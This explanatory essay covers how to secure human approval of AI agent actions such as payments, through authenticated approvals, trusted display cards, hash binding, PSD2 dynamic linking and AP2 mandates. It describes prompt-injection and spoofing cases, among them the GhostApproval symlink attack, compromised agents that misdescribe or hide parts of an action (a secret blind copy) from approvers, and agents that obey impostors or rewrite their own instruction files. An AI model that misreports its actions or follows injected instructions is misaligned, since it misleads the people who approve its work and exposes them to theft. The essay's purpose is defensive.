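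An attacker has to be able to reach a server to break into it, and one that accepts connections only from Nora's own computer is much less exposed. So the finding doesn't mean that an attacker could break into almost half of all MCP servers. The program also had error rates of roughly 4 to 10 percent when the researchers checked how well it detected authorization. But Huang and colleagues found problems in popular projects too. In a separate study of 87 popular MCP-related projects, they found 8 with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. At least one of the 8 has since released a fix.

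Huang and colleagues blame the way developers build servers, not the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification. They propose tying each authorization to a particular caller and checking it on every call. The July 2026 specification helps with part of this. MCP requires servers to verify that an access token, a digital pass, was issued for that server. According to Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, clients must also keep their credentials tied to the authority that issued them. Tabata stresses that these are established login practices. These rules make it harder to use a pass at the wrong service, but an agent with a valid pass may still be acting on a spoofed message.

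### An approval that isn't text

All of this suggests that an approval should reach ordinary code as an authenticated event, and that the model should never infer it from text. In Nora's case, the agent may request a transfer, but separate payment code stores the request under a number and sends the prompt to her phone. When she taps yes, the phone returns that number with proof that the answer came from her device. The code checks both, makes sure nobody has used the answer before, and releases the stored payment.

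Role spoofing can't get past this check, because even a perfect imitation of Nora's writing doesn't produce the event. A copied display name fails too, since the code always compares account IDs, in every channel. With this check, the vending machine's prices would have stayed the same until someone with the authority to change them approved it, even if the agents had fully believed the board minutes. The model can still stop a payment or check with Nora if a request looks fraudulent. An attacker could abuse this to delay a real payment, but that is usually a smaller loss than sending a fraudulent one.

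The rule depends on several conditions, and the documented cases show how it could fail. The list of people who may approve must be stored where the agent can't edit it. Shapira and colleagues' agents could rewrite their own instruction files, which let the impostor reassign control. There must also be no way to bypass the payment code, such as a server that accepts calls from anyone. And the rule protects only the actions a developer applies it to. Few people would want to approve every email, so an agent could still send a false accusation to all its contacts.

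Email is a convenient way to give an agent instructions, but it is weak evidence of who sent them. If Nora writes from the train that the agent should pay an invoice, the agent has only a message with her name on it. Mail systems can often verify which domain a message came from, but not who typed it. It is safer to let an email start a task without approving it. The agent prepares the payment, and the code sends an approval request to Nora's phone. She loses the convenience of approving with a one-line email, at least for actions that are hard to undo.

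In a group chat, the chat service can identify the account behind each message, but a typed "yes, do it" may answer another question or come from a colleague who has no authority over payments. A button is better because the chat service can send the click directly to the payment code with the account's ID and the request number. The button doesn't protect the rest of the conversation, where the agent still gets its tasks and priorities. Shapira and colleagues observed that agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or coercively.

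Authority can also pass to someone else. If Nora goes on holiday, an email saying that Tom may approve payments this week is no better evidence than the forged board minutes, so appointing Tom must also require an authenticated event. A lost or stolen account is harder to handle. The two agents that distrusted the email about a hijacked account also refused the other proof of identity that its sender offered. One replied, "You're offering authentication methods you control." The reasoning was sound, but the same refusal would have locked out a real owner, who needs a way to recover access that doesn't depend on convincing the agent.

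Authenticating a yes doesn't ensure that the request itself is correct. If the attacker's email has already led the agent to put the wrong account number in the transfer, the code will verify Nora's approval correctly and still send the money to the attacker.

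## Does the approval screen show the real action?

Suppose the prompt on Nora's phone reads "Pay the supplier's invoice, 4,800 euros". The amount is right and she owes this supplier money, so she taps yes. But the agent wrote that sentence after reading the attacker's email, and nothing ensures that the account number in the payment order is the supplier's.

An attacker who steers the agent can also control the description that Nora approves. Weng discusses this class of attack under the name Lies-in-the-Loop. The agent may give a misleading summary, bury the harmful part under harmless text or display it in an unreadable encoding. The attacker may not need to control the description at all, because an agent that has accepted the false account number will produce the same reassuring sentence.

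Sending the prompt to a separate device doesn't solve this. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to the attacker. The agent's description of the email is accurate except that it leaves out the copy. The researchers gave this description to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved. All 15 refused when they were instead given a card that ordinary code had generated from the email's actual fields, with both recipients in the title. The test didn't use human approvers, but a person would also have had trouble with the agent's description, since it contained nothing to object to.

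Ordinary software often doesn't ensure that the approval screen shows the real action. When Kodathala and colleagues tested the forms that MCP servers can send to users, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after an "accept". They also audited ten software kits for building agents. The kits that passed an action's details to the approval step in structured form left developers to display them. Only one, OpenClaw, came with an approval card that made invisible characters visible and limited the length of the text.

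### What you see is what you sign

Designers of digital signatures faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A signature covers the data in a file, but the signer sees a program's rendering of that data. A contract with a field that changes with the date can display one price on the day of signing and another a month later, and the signature stays valid. The principle "what you see is what you sign" requires the display to match the signed data.

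Some banks give customers a small card reader with its own screen. The reader displays the amount and the payee's account and calculates a code from those same details. Malware on the customer's computer can still request a different payment, but the reader will display it. A hardware wallet, a device that stores the keys to someone's cryptocurrency, is meant to work the same way, with the transaction details going straight from a protected chip to the device's screen. In Drimer and Murdoch's relay attack, the only screen the diner could check belonged to the fake terminal.

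Weng describes the problem as "old and solved" in banking and hardware wallets, but the theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, suggests that hardware wallets have not fully solved it. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, the largest known theft of cryptocurrency, and the FBI attributed it to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that could pay out only after several people had signed. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a website run by Safe, the company behind the wallet software. The thieves had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the website's code. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

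The attack would have passed most of the checks described so far. The website was at its real address, the right people signed, and their signatures were genuine. The signers had hardware wallets, but these devices did not show the transaction in terms that a person could compare with a routine transfer. The signers approved it anyway, which the industry calls blind signing. Requiring several signatures added little protection because all the signers relied on the same altered website.

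A trusted screen can therefore fail even when nobody has tampered with it. It has to show the action in a form people can check against what they intended, which is harder for more complicated actions.

### Four conditions for an honest prompt

Weng's consent integrity (June 2026) applies the signing principle to AI agents through four conditions:

1. A trusted program outside the agent generates the display from the action itself, and never from the agent's description of it.
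2. The display includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data is going, or whether the action reads passwords, deletes something permanently or writes outside the project folder.
3. The display and the person's answer travel over a trusted path.
4. No other action can run under the approval.

In Nora's case, the trusted program would intercept the payment order on its way to the bank, read the account number from it and show that number on her phone. The agent could still add a comment, but the program would label it as untrusted. The fourth condition concerns changes made after Nora answers, which a truthful display can't prevent.

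The second condition is easy to meet for a payment, because a payment order has only a few fields and they mean what they appear to mean. Weng worked on a harder case, agents that write software and type commands into a shell. One short command can start another program, run a long script or unpack hidden text. The trusted program therefore needs an analyser to work out what a command will do, and no analyser can do this for every command. For example, it can't read programs that come only in compiled form.

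An analyser that displayed only what it could classify would be dangerous. If it recognised that a command creates a file but couldn't read the program that the command also starts, the prompt would mention only the file, and the person would assume there was nothing else to worry about. Weng therefore requires the analyser to apply the label "uninspectable" or "high-risk" to anything it can't classify. Even if the person learns only that the command's effects are unknown, that is a reason to refuse. Weng wants to rule out silent bypasses, in which a risky action goes ahead without the prompt showing either the risk or the analyser's failure to classify it.

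### Counting silent passes and needless prompts

Weng built a prototype of the analyser and tested it on two public catalogues that others maintain. GTFOBins documents ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands. The other catalogue, tldr-pages, contains 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype skips the prompt when a command uses a tool on its trusted list and the analyser finds nothing dangerous in the command.

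| What the prototype did | Documented abuses | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Let the command pass without a prompt | 133 (10.0%) | about 1,180 (4.1%) |
| Named a specific danger | 405 (30.5%) | about 2,560 (8.9%) |
| Marked the command uninspectable | 792 (59.5%) | about 25,050 (87.0%) |

The 133 silent passes vary in seriousness. In 85 of them, the command wrote to a folder for temporary files, and 8 were basic operations such as creating a directory. Another 19 wrote files inside the project that would do harm only if a later command used them. The remaining 21 were real gaps, where a trusted tool could do something the analyser didn't check for. Weng still counts all 133, which seems right, since an attacker can combine steps that look harmless one at a time.

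The prototype's results on ordinary commands are a bigger obstacle to using it. A developer whose agent ran 200 commands a day, in the same mix as the catalogue, would get about 192 prompts, and about 174 of them would report only that the analyser couldn't determine what the command does. Real use would probably produce fewer prompts, because most developers never touch most of the catalogue's 6,503 tools. Everyday work relies heavily on a few common ones, which are easier to put on a trusted list.

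The table also shows that the uninspectable label is weak evidence of danger. The prototype attached it to a larger share of the ordinary commands than of the abuses, partly because GTFOBins concentrates on standard tools, many of them on the trusted list, while tldr-pages includes thousands of obscure ones. Still, the prototype caught two thirds of the abuses it detected (792 of 1,197) only by labelling them uninspectable, and it gave most harmless commands the same label. The prompts that name a specific danger are more informative, but they appeared for fewer than a third of the abuses.

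Almost all the uninspectable commands, 83.4 percent of the whole catalogue, got that label only because their tool wasn't on the trusted list. Adding tools to the list would remove those prompts, but it would also give attackers more tools that can pass silently. All 133 silent passes involved a trusted tool. A shorter list would let fewer abuses through but show the person even more uninformative prompts. Weng concludes that a program that examines commands only just before they run can adjust this trade-off but can't avoid it.

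Better analysis helps somewhat. When Weng extended the prototype to recognise more writes to sensitive places and more ways of reading passwords, and to look inside nested commands, the silent passes fell from 15.0 to 10.0 percent. A developer can also give the agent narrower tools, whose requests are easier to analyse. In the system that Kodathala and colleagues built, each tool has a fixed set of fields, and the gateway rejects a request with any other field. A payment may contain only one amount. An agent that can pay only through such a tool never shows Nora a command that she has to decode.

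Weng assumed a trusted path without building one, and also assumed that the agent could not get around the program that intercepts its actions. Without a trusted path, an agent could draw over an honest prompt or answer it. If the agent could get around the intercepting program, it could skip the prompt altogether. The experiments therefore measured how well the analyser describes commands, and they involved no live agents. Weng acknowledges these limits, and also reports that an earlier version of the prototype scored zero silent passes on Weng's own examples while missing common abuses.

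### A card drawn by the browser

Irshad and colleagues applied the same idea to agents that use web pages, and they did build a separate display for the approval. Their Verifiable Action Card (September 2026) appears in the browser's own interface, which a web page can't write to. Before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the form and puts the true destination, recipient and amount on the card. The code doesn't use the button's label, so a button labelled "Save draft" that actually makes a transfer produces a card describing a transfer. The most prominent option on the card is to deny the action.

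A page could still display a convincing copy of the card, much as the fake PayPal page in the 2006 phishing study displayed a copy of the address bar. Clicking "approve" on the copy wouldn't authorize anything, because the browser accepts an answer only from the real card. The copy becomes dangerous if it prompts the user for something worth stealing, such as a password.

The researchers tested the card on 24 scenarios (13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks) in a working browser with real language models. They compared it with no approval step and with a conventional prompt that took its wording from the page.

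| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Prompt worded from the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

Agents completed almost as many tasks with the card as without it, when they already failed about a fifth. The conventional prompt barely reduced the attacks. Irshad and colleagues give inconsistent ranges for how often attacks succeeded against individual models without any approval step. The range is 68 to 100 percent in the abstract and results, but it starts at 80 in the list of contributions. The results for each model support the wider range, because attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 68 percent of the time. The 100 percent figure is unreliable because it comes from a model that supplied only 7 of the 293 trials across all versions of the approval step.

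In the experiment, a program stood in for the human and followed a different rule for each kind of prompt. With the conventional prompt, it refused if the text contained an alarming word, such as "delete" or "transfer", that was missing from the user's instruction. With the card, it refused every action that the browser's software had already marked as high-risk. Neither rule required the program to detect a wrong recipient or amount.

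One attack looked harmless until after the approval, when the page swapped in the attacker's account. The browser stopped it by comparing the outgoing payment with the approved one. For the other attacks, the drop to 0 percent mainly shows that the software's risk rule separated them from the legitimate tasks without a mistake. This is useful, but the browser could have blocked those attacks by refusing high-risk actions automatically, without displaying a card. Irshad and colleagues describe their stand-in as a diligent user who acts on the evidence, and they say a study with real people has to follow. They also wrote the scenarios themselves, so Weng's experience with home-made examples is a reason for caution.

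The risk rule would work poorly on Nora's invoice. It marks a payment as high-risk if the recipient is an outside party that the user's instruction didn't mention. Nora told the agent to pay the invoice but, like most people, didn't give the account number. The rule could therefore flag the supplier's real account as well as the attacker's, and the stand-in would refuse both payments. Nora would have to read the account number to tell them apart.

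A card would help her more if it also gave her something to compare the number with. It could show that her last three payments to this supplier went to a different account, or that the new number first appeared in an email this morning. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* similarly recommends presenting the origin of information as evidence that a person can read and check. The system by Kodathala and colleagues includes a simple version, a check for first-time recipients. All of this only works if the agent can't edit the record of earlier payments.

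### What a truthful card is worth

Kodathala and colleagues tried to measure how much the source of the displayed text matters. They replayed 609 combinations of a normal task and an attack from AgentDojo, the simulated office used in the role-spoofing tests, and had the agent lie about what it was doing. They used simulated approvers instead of people, one of which compared the text on the screen with the task. When the agent wrote the text, this approver let 54 percent of the attacks through. When trusted code generated the text, 3 percent got through, all of them actions that the system's rules allowed without asking for approval.

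Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. The trusted card made no difference to this approver because it also included the agent's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted. Attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time with or without the card. When the researchers removed the box, the rate fell to 5 percent. Nobody knows how many people behave like this approver, but a designer can avoid the question by leaving the explanation out. Nora already knows why she wants to pay the invoice, so repeating her reason mostly makes the payment feel familiar.

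The full set of 15 language models refused 98 percent of the attacks when they saw the card, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the agent's description. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests with the card and none without it. Most of these mistaken refusals occurred because the test messages contained placeholder text instead of real content, and the models objected to sending it. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2 percent. A fuller card still gives an approver more to object to, and some of the objections will be wrong.

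How much the screen should display depends on the action. European payment rules require the amount and the payee, which cover most of what can go wrong with a transfer. An email can also do harm through its text or an extra recipient. When the researchers used a card limited to the amount and payee for all kinds of actions, a more fallible simulated approver let through 20 percent of the attacks, compared with 6 percent for the full card. The payee field can also mislead. The sample approval card for the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google system for purchases by agents, displays a name that the merchant chooses, but the payment depends on the merchant's ID, so two different payees can look identical. The protocol's designers ask developers to use a trusted display, and the weakness is in the sample, but Nora's prompt would have the same fault if it displayed "your supplier" without an account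 number.

Generating the card with trusted code also moves the risk to the computer that supplies the card. In the system by Kodathala and colleagues, Nora would approve the payment with a passkey, a cryptographic key on her phone. The phone signs a code that represents the payment but doesn't display what the code means, so she relies on a web page for that. The agent can't alter the page, but someone who broke into the server behind it could show her one payment and have her phone sign another. Kodathala and colleagues state that they assume the page shows the real payment, an assumption that failed at Bybit.

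In the experiments, the phone gave no measurable advantage over a trusted card on the agent's own computer. This is unsurprising, because the simulated attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's screen. A separate device is worth having against an attacker who does control the screen, if it can display the payment in a form Nora understands.

### GhostApproval

In July 2026, the security company Wiz published an attack called GhostApproval, which affected six coding assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. The attacker hid a link, which is a file that points to another file elsewhere on the computer, in a project the developer had downloaded. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, several of the tools asked the developer to approve a change to a harmless-looking file,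 but the change went to a sensitive file outside the project, which could let an attacker take over the machine.

The companies disagreed about whether this was a flaw. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated it as one and released fixes. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had not fixed anything by the time Wiz published. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, replied that a user who trusts a folder and approves a change to it is responsible for that decision. It said the attack was "outside our threat model", meaning the attacks it undertakes to defend against. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*, the company also said it had added protections before it received Wiz's report.

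It's hard to hold the developer in this attack responsible for approving the change when the prompt hid which file it would affect. They had trusted a folder and approved an edit to one file, but the tool edited a different file outside that folder. Anthropic's argument still has some merit. A downloaded project can contain scripts that the developer will eventually run, so opening one from a stranger is risky whatever the prompts show, and a vendor can't vet every project.

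The remedy is also much simpler than Weng's analyser. Wiz advised vendors to check where a link leads before asking for approval, and to warn the user if a change would be made outside the project. The operating system can look up a link's destination, so there is no need to guess what a program might do. Writes outside the trusted folder are among the facts that a prompt must disclose under Weng's second condition, and they may be the easiest of those facts to determine.

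The argument continued in November, when 송태섭 (2026), in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, an article on the South Korean news site Wikitree, described a security researcher's complaint about the Claude Code extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. The extension has more than 30 million installs. The researcher found that its prompts still displayed the link's harmless name, although the command-line version now displays the real destination. Adversa AI, a security firm, said that Anthropic had rejected its report about the command-line version, then quietly improved the display a few weeks later. This makes it hard to know what the earlier protections covered.

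Anthropic did not treat the researcher's report as a vulnerability. According to the researcher, whose account 송태섭 takes from two security news sites, the company replied that the approval prompt is the safeguard and that the details it displays are not part of the security control. The researcher asked why the tool requests approval for such links at all if opening a folder means trusting every link inside it.

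If Anthropic did say this, it was describing a prompt that gives the developer a chance to stop the agent but no assurance about what they are allowing. That can be enough for someone who investigates every request independently, and the researcher does recommend looking up the real destination by hand until a fix arrives. But few people will do that dozens of times a day, and the tool could do it for them. Anthropic's engineers seem to take the problem more seriously than the reply suggests. Besides the change to the command-line prompt, Claude Code's *Changelog* lists a fix for a related fault, in which someone could swap a link after the permission check and so send a change outside the approved location.

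## Is the approved action the one carried out?

Suppose the prompt on Nora's phone correctly shows 4,800 euros and the supplier's account number, and she taps yes. The agent still has to fill in the bank's payment form and submit it. If the account number changes before then, the bank receives a genuine approval with a payment that Nora never saw.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks something at one moment and relies on it later, when it may have changed. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains why browser agents are badly exposed to it. After an agent looks at a page, its language model needs several seconds or more to choose the next step. The page's scripts keep running during that time, so the click may land on something other than what the agent saw. Browsers offer no way to check a page and act on it in one indivisible step. Checking the page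 again just before the click shortens the gap but doesn't remove it.

To close the gap, code outside the agent waits until the action is about to run, then compares all of it, in its final form, with what Nora approved. If they differ, the code refuses the action or asks her again. The browser that Irshad and colleagues built used this check to catch the page that swapped in the attacker's account. It doesn't matter when or how the page made the switch, because the check uses the values that are being sent.

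Not all released software follows this rule. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) tested a few products, chosen for the purpose, in September 2026. Some ran a changed action under an earlier approval, while OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, blocked it.

A shared protocol can also lead developers to make this mistake. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for passing tasks between agents from different makers. A task can enter a state called "authorization required" while it waits for someone to supply a permission or a credential. A developer might assume that when the wait ends, whatever the task then contains has been approved. According to Kumar, the project has since clarified that this state only coordinates the work and doesn't grant permission for anything. Whoever builds the system or issues the credential has to define the authorized action and check it again at the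 time of use.

### What the approval has to record

A comparison catches changes only in the fields it covers. If it covered just the payee and the amount, it wouldn't notice the same payment going out twice. For Nora's invoice, the record needs at least six fields:

| Field | Nora's approval | Change it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The supplier, by a fixed ID | A payment to another company with a similar name |
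| Account | The supplier's account number | The right name with the attacker's account behind it |
| Amount | 4,800.00 | An extra zero |
| Currency | Euros | 4,800 pounds instead of 4,800 euros |
| Time limit | Ten minutes after her tap | An old approval that turns up next week, when she has already paid by hand |
| Single use | A request number that works once | A second copy of the same payment |

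The record should also name the operation, because a standing order for 4,800 euros a month has the same payee, account, amount and currency as a single payment of 4,800 euros.

Even without an attacker, an agent may send the same order twice if the bank's reply gets lost. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) simulated repeated and redirected payments under the first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Checking only the signature and expiry date stopped none of them, but a verifier that also accepted each approval only once, and only for the right task, agent and merchant, stopped them all. Both safeguards were necessary because single use doesn't prevent an attacker from sending an unused approval to the wrong merchant.

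The researchers, who work at eBay, designed the attacks and both verifiers, so the scores of 0 and 100 percent follow almost directly from the set-up. Their overhead figures are more informative. At 10,000 transactions per second, a check took about 3.8 milliseconds. The verifier could also delete a used number once the approval had expired, which keeps the list of used numbers short.

If the code looks up the number and marks it as used in two separate steps, two copies of an order that arrive at the same instant can both pass. *CONTINUITY* (2026) therefore describes a design that checks and marks the number in one step, before the payment goes out. Its prototype did this in the memory of a single program. A connection to a real bank can fail halfway, leaving the approval marked as used when nobody knows whether the money has moved. The software has to check that before it asks Nora for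 a new approval.

An approval can also lapse while every field stays the same, for example because Nora withdraws it. When the money leaves, the code has to check that the same approval is still in force and covers the current invoice. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gives an example about a ticket, adapted here to an invoice. Nora approves an invoice, the supplier corrects it, and she approves the corrected version but then withdraws that second approval. Her first approval is still in force, and the corrected invoice is the current one. Code that checks these two facts separately would accept a record that combines the two approvals, although no approval in force covers the corrected invoice.

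### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two payment orders with the same hash. Trusted code can therefore hash everything Nora approved and keep the result where the agent can't change it. Just before the order goes out, the code hashes the outgoing order and compares the two hashes. If they match, every field is as Nora approved it. Weng's prototype uses this check and refuses any action whose hash differs from the approved one.

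A hash doesn't show who approved the payment, because anyone can compute one. Nora's phone therefore creates a digital signature by signing the hash with a secret key, and the bank checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who changes the account number can compute the new hash but can't sign it. The signed data must include the time limit and the request number, because otherwise an attacker could resend the old details with the old signature and the bank would accept them.

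Both sides must format the fields identically, since "4800" and "4800.00" have different hashes. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which covers using AP2 with the Universal Commerce Protocol (an open standard for shopping through agents), requires a single standard format for all such data. If two programs format a payment differently, the verifier usually refuses a payment it should have allowed, which is inconvenient but safe.

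The problem is worse when two programs read the same signed field differently. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example. A program that reads the amount as dollars sets a limit a hundred times higher than one that reads it as cents, and the signature is valid either way.

### Dynamic linking in European law

Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) already requires banks to tie many online approvals to a specific payment. The regulation is the technical standard for strong customer authentication under PSD2, the EU's second Payment Services Directive. Such authentication requires the payer to supply at least two of three kinds of evidence: something she knows, something she has, and a physical trait. This produces an authentication code, which Article 4 allows the bank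 to accept only once.

Article 5 requires this code to be tied to the amount and payee that the bank shows the payer, which is called dynamic linking. The bank must also protect the displayed information against tampering from the time the code is created until it is used. If Nora's agent replaced the supplier with another payee after she approved the payment, her code would no longer work.

Neither article sets a time limit for an unused code, and Article 5 lets banks choose the technology. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, confirmed that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code. A bank can therefore comply by doing all the linking on its servers, and Nora's phone may then hold no independent proof of what she approved.

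The rule is looser for batches. When a payer approves several payments together, the code must be specific to the total and the payees, but Article 5 doesn't mention the amount for each payee. Suppose Nora approves 4,800 euros for the supplier and 200 for the window cleaner. If someone swapped the two amounts, the total and the payees would stay the same, and a bank that linked the code only to what the article lists would accept it. Batches can also be too long for anyone to read. A question to the EBA described files that might contain thousands of account numbers.

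Banks may also skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to 30 euros, until the payer has both made more than five in a row and spent more than 100 euros in total. They may also skip it for repeats of a payment with the same amount and payee, for payments that their fraud systems rate as low-risk, and for payments to payees on a list that the customer has approved. Changing the list requires strong authentication, but the article on trusted payees sets no maximum amount for later payments. If Nora once added the attacker's account by mistake, her bank might not ask her again. As the owner of a firm, she might use a dedicated corporate payment system, which the authorities can exempt if they consider it at least as secure.

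### Secure Payment Confirmation

In an online shop, the customer usually sees the amount on a page that the merchant controls. Under W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft from the web's main standards body, the merchant instead passes the payment details to the browser, which shows them in a window that the page's code can't bypass. The customer confirms with a passkey, and her device signs the displayed details together with a one-time number from the bank. Banks could already have put payment details into an ordinary passkey login, but no standard specified their format or required the browser to show them.

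The merchant still supplies the details, so a signature isn't enough. A dishonest merchant could tell the bank the payment is $100 and tell the browser it is $1. The customer would then validly sign a payment of $1. The bank catches this by comparing the signed amount and payee with the transaction it is about to authorize. It also has to check that the signed message is a payment confirmation, or someone could pass it off as a login. W3C notes that without such a system, the bank has to trust that the merchant displayed the right amount.

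The current version dates from 2 July 2026 and is still a draft. W3C wants to see two independent implementations that work with each other before the draft can advance. W3C's earlier announcement, *Call for Implementations*, presented the system as a way to produce the evidence of consent that PSD2 and similar rules require. The system suits a shop better than Nora's invoice, because it identifies the payee by name and web address instead of an account number. It also requires someone to confirm each payment.

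### Signed mandates

AP2 also covers purchases that an agent makes while nobody is watching. Google introduced the protocol in 2025. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explains that the donation was meant to keep AP2 from depending on one company's platform. Two FIDO working groups are to continue the work, according to the AP2 project.

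AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds of signed approval, called mandates. The merchant first signs the checkout, which lists the items and the price. A checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy the items, and a payment mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay. Both contain the hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so a payment mandate for one basket can't be used to pay for another.

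If the user is present, she approves the final purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen whose software must not involve a language model. If she will be away, she approves open mandates, which set limits instead of specifying a final purchase. The agent later fills in the details and signs the result with its own key, and each company that receives it checks that the purchase is within her limits. In the sample in AP2's documentation, an open mandate allows one shop to charge up to $200 within an hour, and the agent uses it 13 seconds later for a $199 purchase.

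| | Dynamic linking | Secure Payment Confirmation | AP2 mandates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval fixes | Amount and payee | Amount, currency, payee's name or website, means of payment | The same payment details, plus the merchant's signed checkout |
| Where the payer sees it | The bank chooses | The browser's own window | A trusted surface |
| Payments while the payer is away | Mainly through batches and exemptions | No | Yes, within limits she has approved |
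| Status | Binding law in the EU | Draft of July 2026 | Version 0.2, April 2026 |

AP2's protection against reuse depends partly on the agent obeying a rule. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it receives a rejection. AP2's *Flow Examples* says this rule is meant to prevent double spending. But the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, and a hijacked agent can ignore the rule, so the companies that receive the mandates have to keep track of earlier uses themselves.

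*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough security analysis of version 0.2 so far. It catalogues 48 threats and rates 8 of them high in at least one type of deployment. The team found no complete public deployment, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight high-rated threats.

Their main conclusion is that a valid signature doesn't show what the user wanted if someone manipulated the agent before the signing. Feeding the agent false information at that stage scored 7.2 out of 10 for severity, while reusing a signed mandate scored 6.3, or 6.7 with several agents. This ranking depends on the scoring method. Reuse scores higher on the conventional half (8.9 against 8.3) and falls behind only because the other half measures how much an attack exploits the behaviour of AI. The scores are also for systems without defences. Even so,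 the conclusion fits Nora's case, in which the attacker's email arrives before there is anything to sign.

Card companies are building similar records. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, announced on 5 March 2026, links the customer's identity, her instructions and the outcome in one tamper-resistant record, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. It is meant to work with AP2. When the customer is absent, it gives the merchant information to decide whether to ask for another confirmation, as The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports. Such a record is useful in a dispute, which usually happens after the money has gone.

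### Mistaken and broad approvals

If the prompt had shown the attacker's account number and Nora had tapped yes, the binding would protect the attacker's payment. The hash would match, the bank's code would be valid, and nobody could redirect the money. If the agent then found the supplier's real account number on an old invoice and corrected the order, the binding would block the correction until Nora approved it. This is right, because the binding can't distinguish a correction from an attack.

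An approval such as "spend up to 500 euros this week" sets a maximum and a time limit but no payee, so a payment of 499 euros to the attacker satisfies it. If the limit is checked for each payment but not for the total, ten such payments satisfy it too. AP2 has separate fields for the largest single payment, the total budget, the number of payments and the permitted payees. For Nora, the list of payees would help most. If it contained only her supplier's verified account, a payment to the attacker would fail whatever the amount.

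A budget works only if someone tracks the total spent, which is difficult when several companies handle the payments. With a 500-euro budget, two companies that each saw only half of the agent's purchases could each let 500 euros through. EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind the EMV standards for payment cards, published a draft on 1 September that proposes a shared record of what the customer authorized, covering recurring purchases and cumulative budgets. The consultation ran until 30 September. No company has to adopt the proposal yet, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*.

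Even a list of exact payments can permit too much. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Before leaving, the payer approves the four recipients, one alternative recipient for each payment, and a rule that at most one recipient may change. The payer's firm later decides that the 12-unit payment should go to its alternative recipient, but the payments fall due before the bank can verify this decision.

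If the bank only caps the total amount sent to alternative recipients, the cap has to be 12 so that the largest payment can change recipient. A hijacked agent can then send the 12 units to the old recipient and all three smaller payments to their alternatives. All 24 units go to the wrong recipients, although the payer approved each payment individually. If the bank allows only one payment to an alternative recipient, the worst loss is 16 units, which is the 12 plus one of the smaller payments.

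Any rule that does better would also block a plan the payer approved, because changing only the recipient of that smaller payment was also permitted. In the researchers' tests on adapted payment data, limiting the number of changes instead of their total amount cut the worst-case loss by 10 to 17 percent in two exploratory comparisons and by less than 3 percent in another. The loss falls to zero only if the bank can verify the current plan before it has to pay.

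## Do people notice a dangerous request?

Suppose trusted code writes the prompt on Nora's phone. The prompt shows the attacker's account number correctly, and her approval can release only that one payment. Nobody has forged anything, but Nora may still tap yes. She has approved dozens of harmless requests from her agent this month, and this one looks much the same.

Habituation, a weaker response to something a person has seen many times, makes Nora less likely to read the prompt. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little, makes her less likely to doubt the prompt if she does read it.

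### Habituation

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on habituation. In the first, participants looked at security warnings over a five-day working week while a brain scanner and an eye tracker recorded their responses. Their attention fell as the warnings repeated and recovered only partly overnight, so it declined over the week. In the second, people installed apps on their mobile devices for three weeks and heeded the permission warnings less and less. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked through the same dialog many times in quick succession. When its text changed, only 14 percent noticed immediately.

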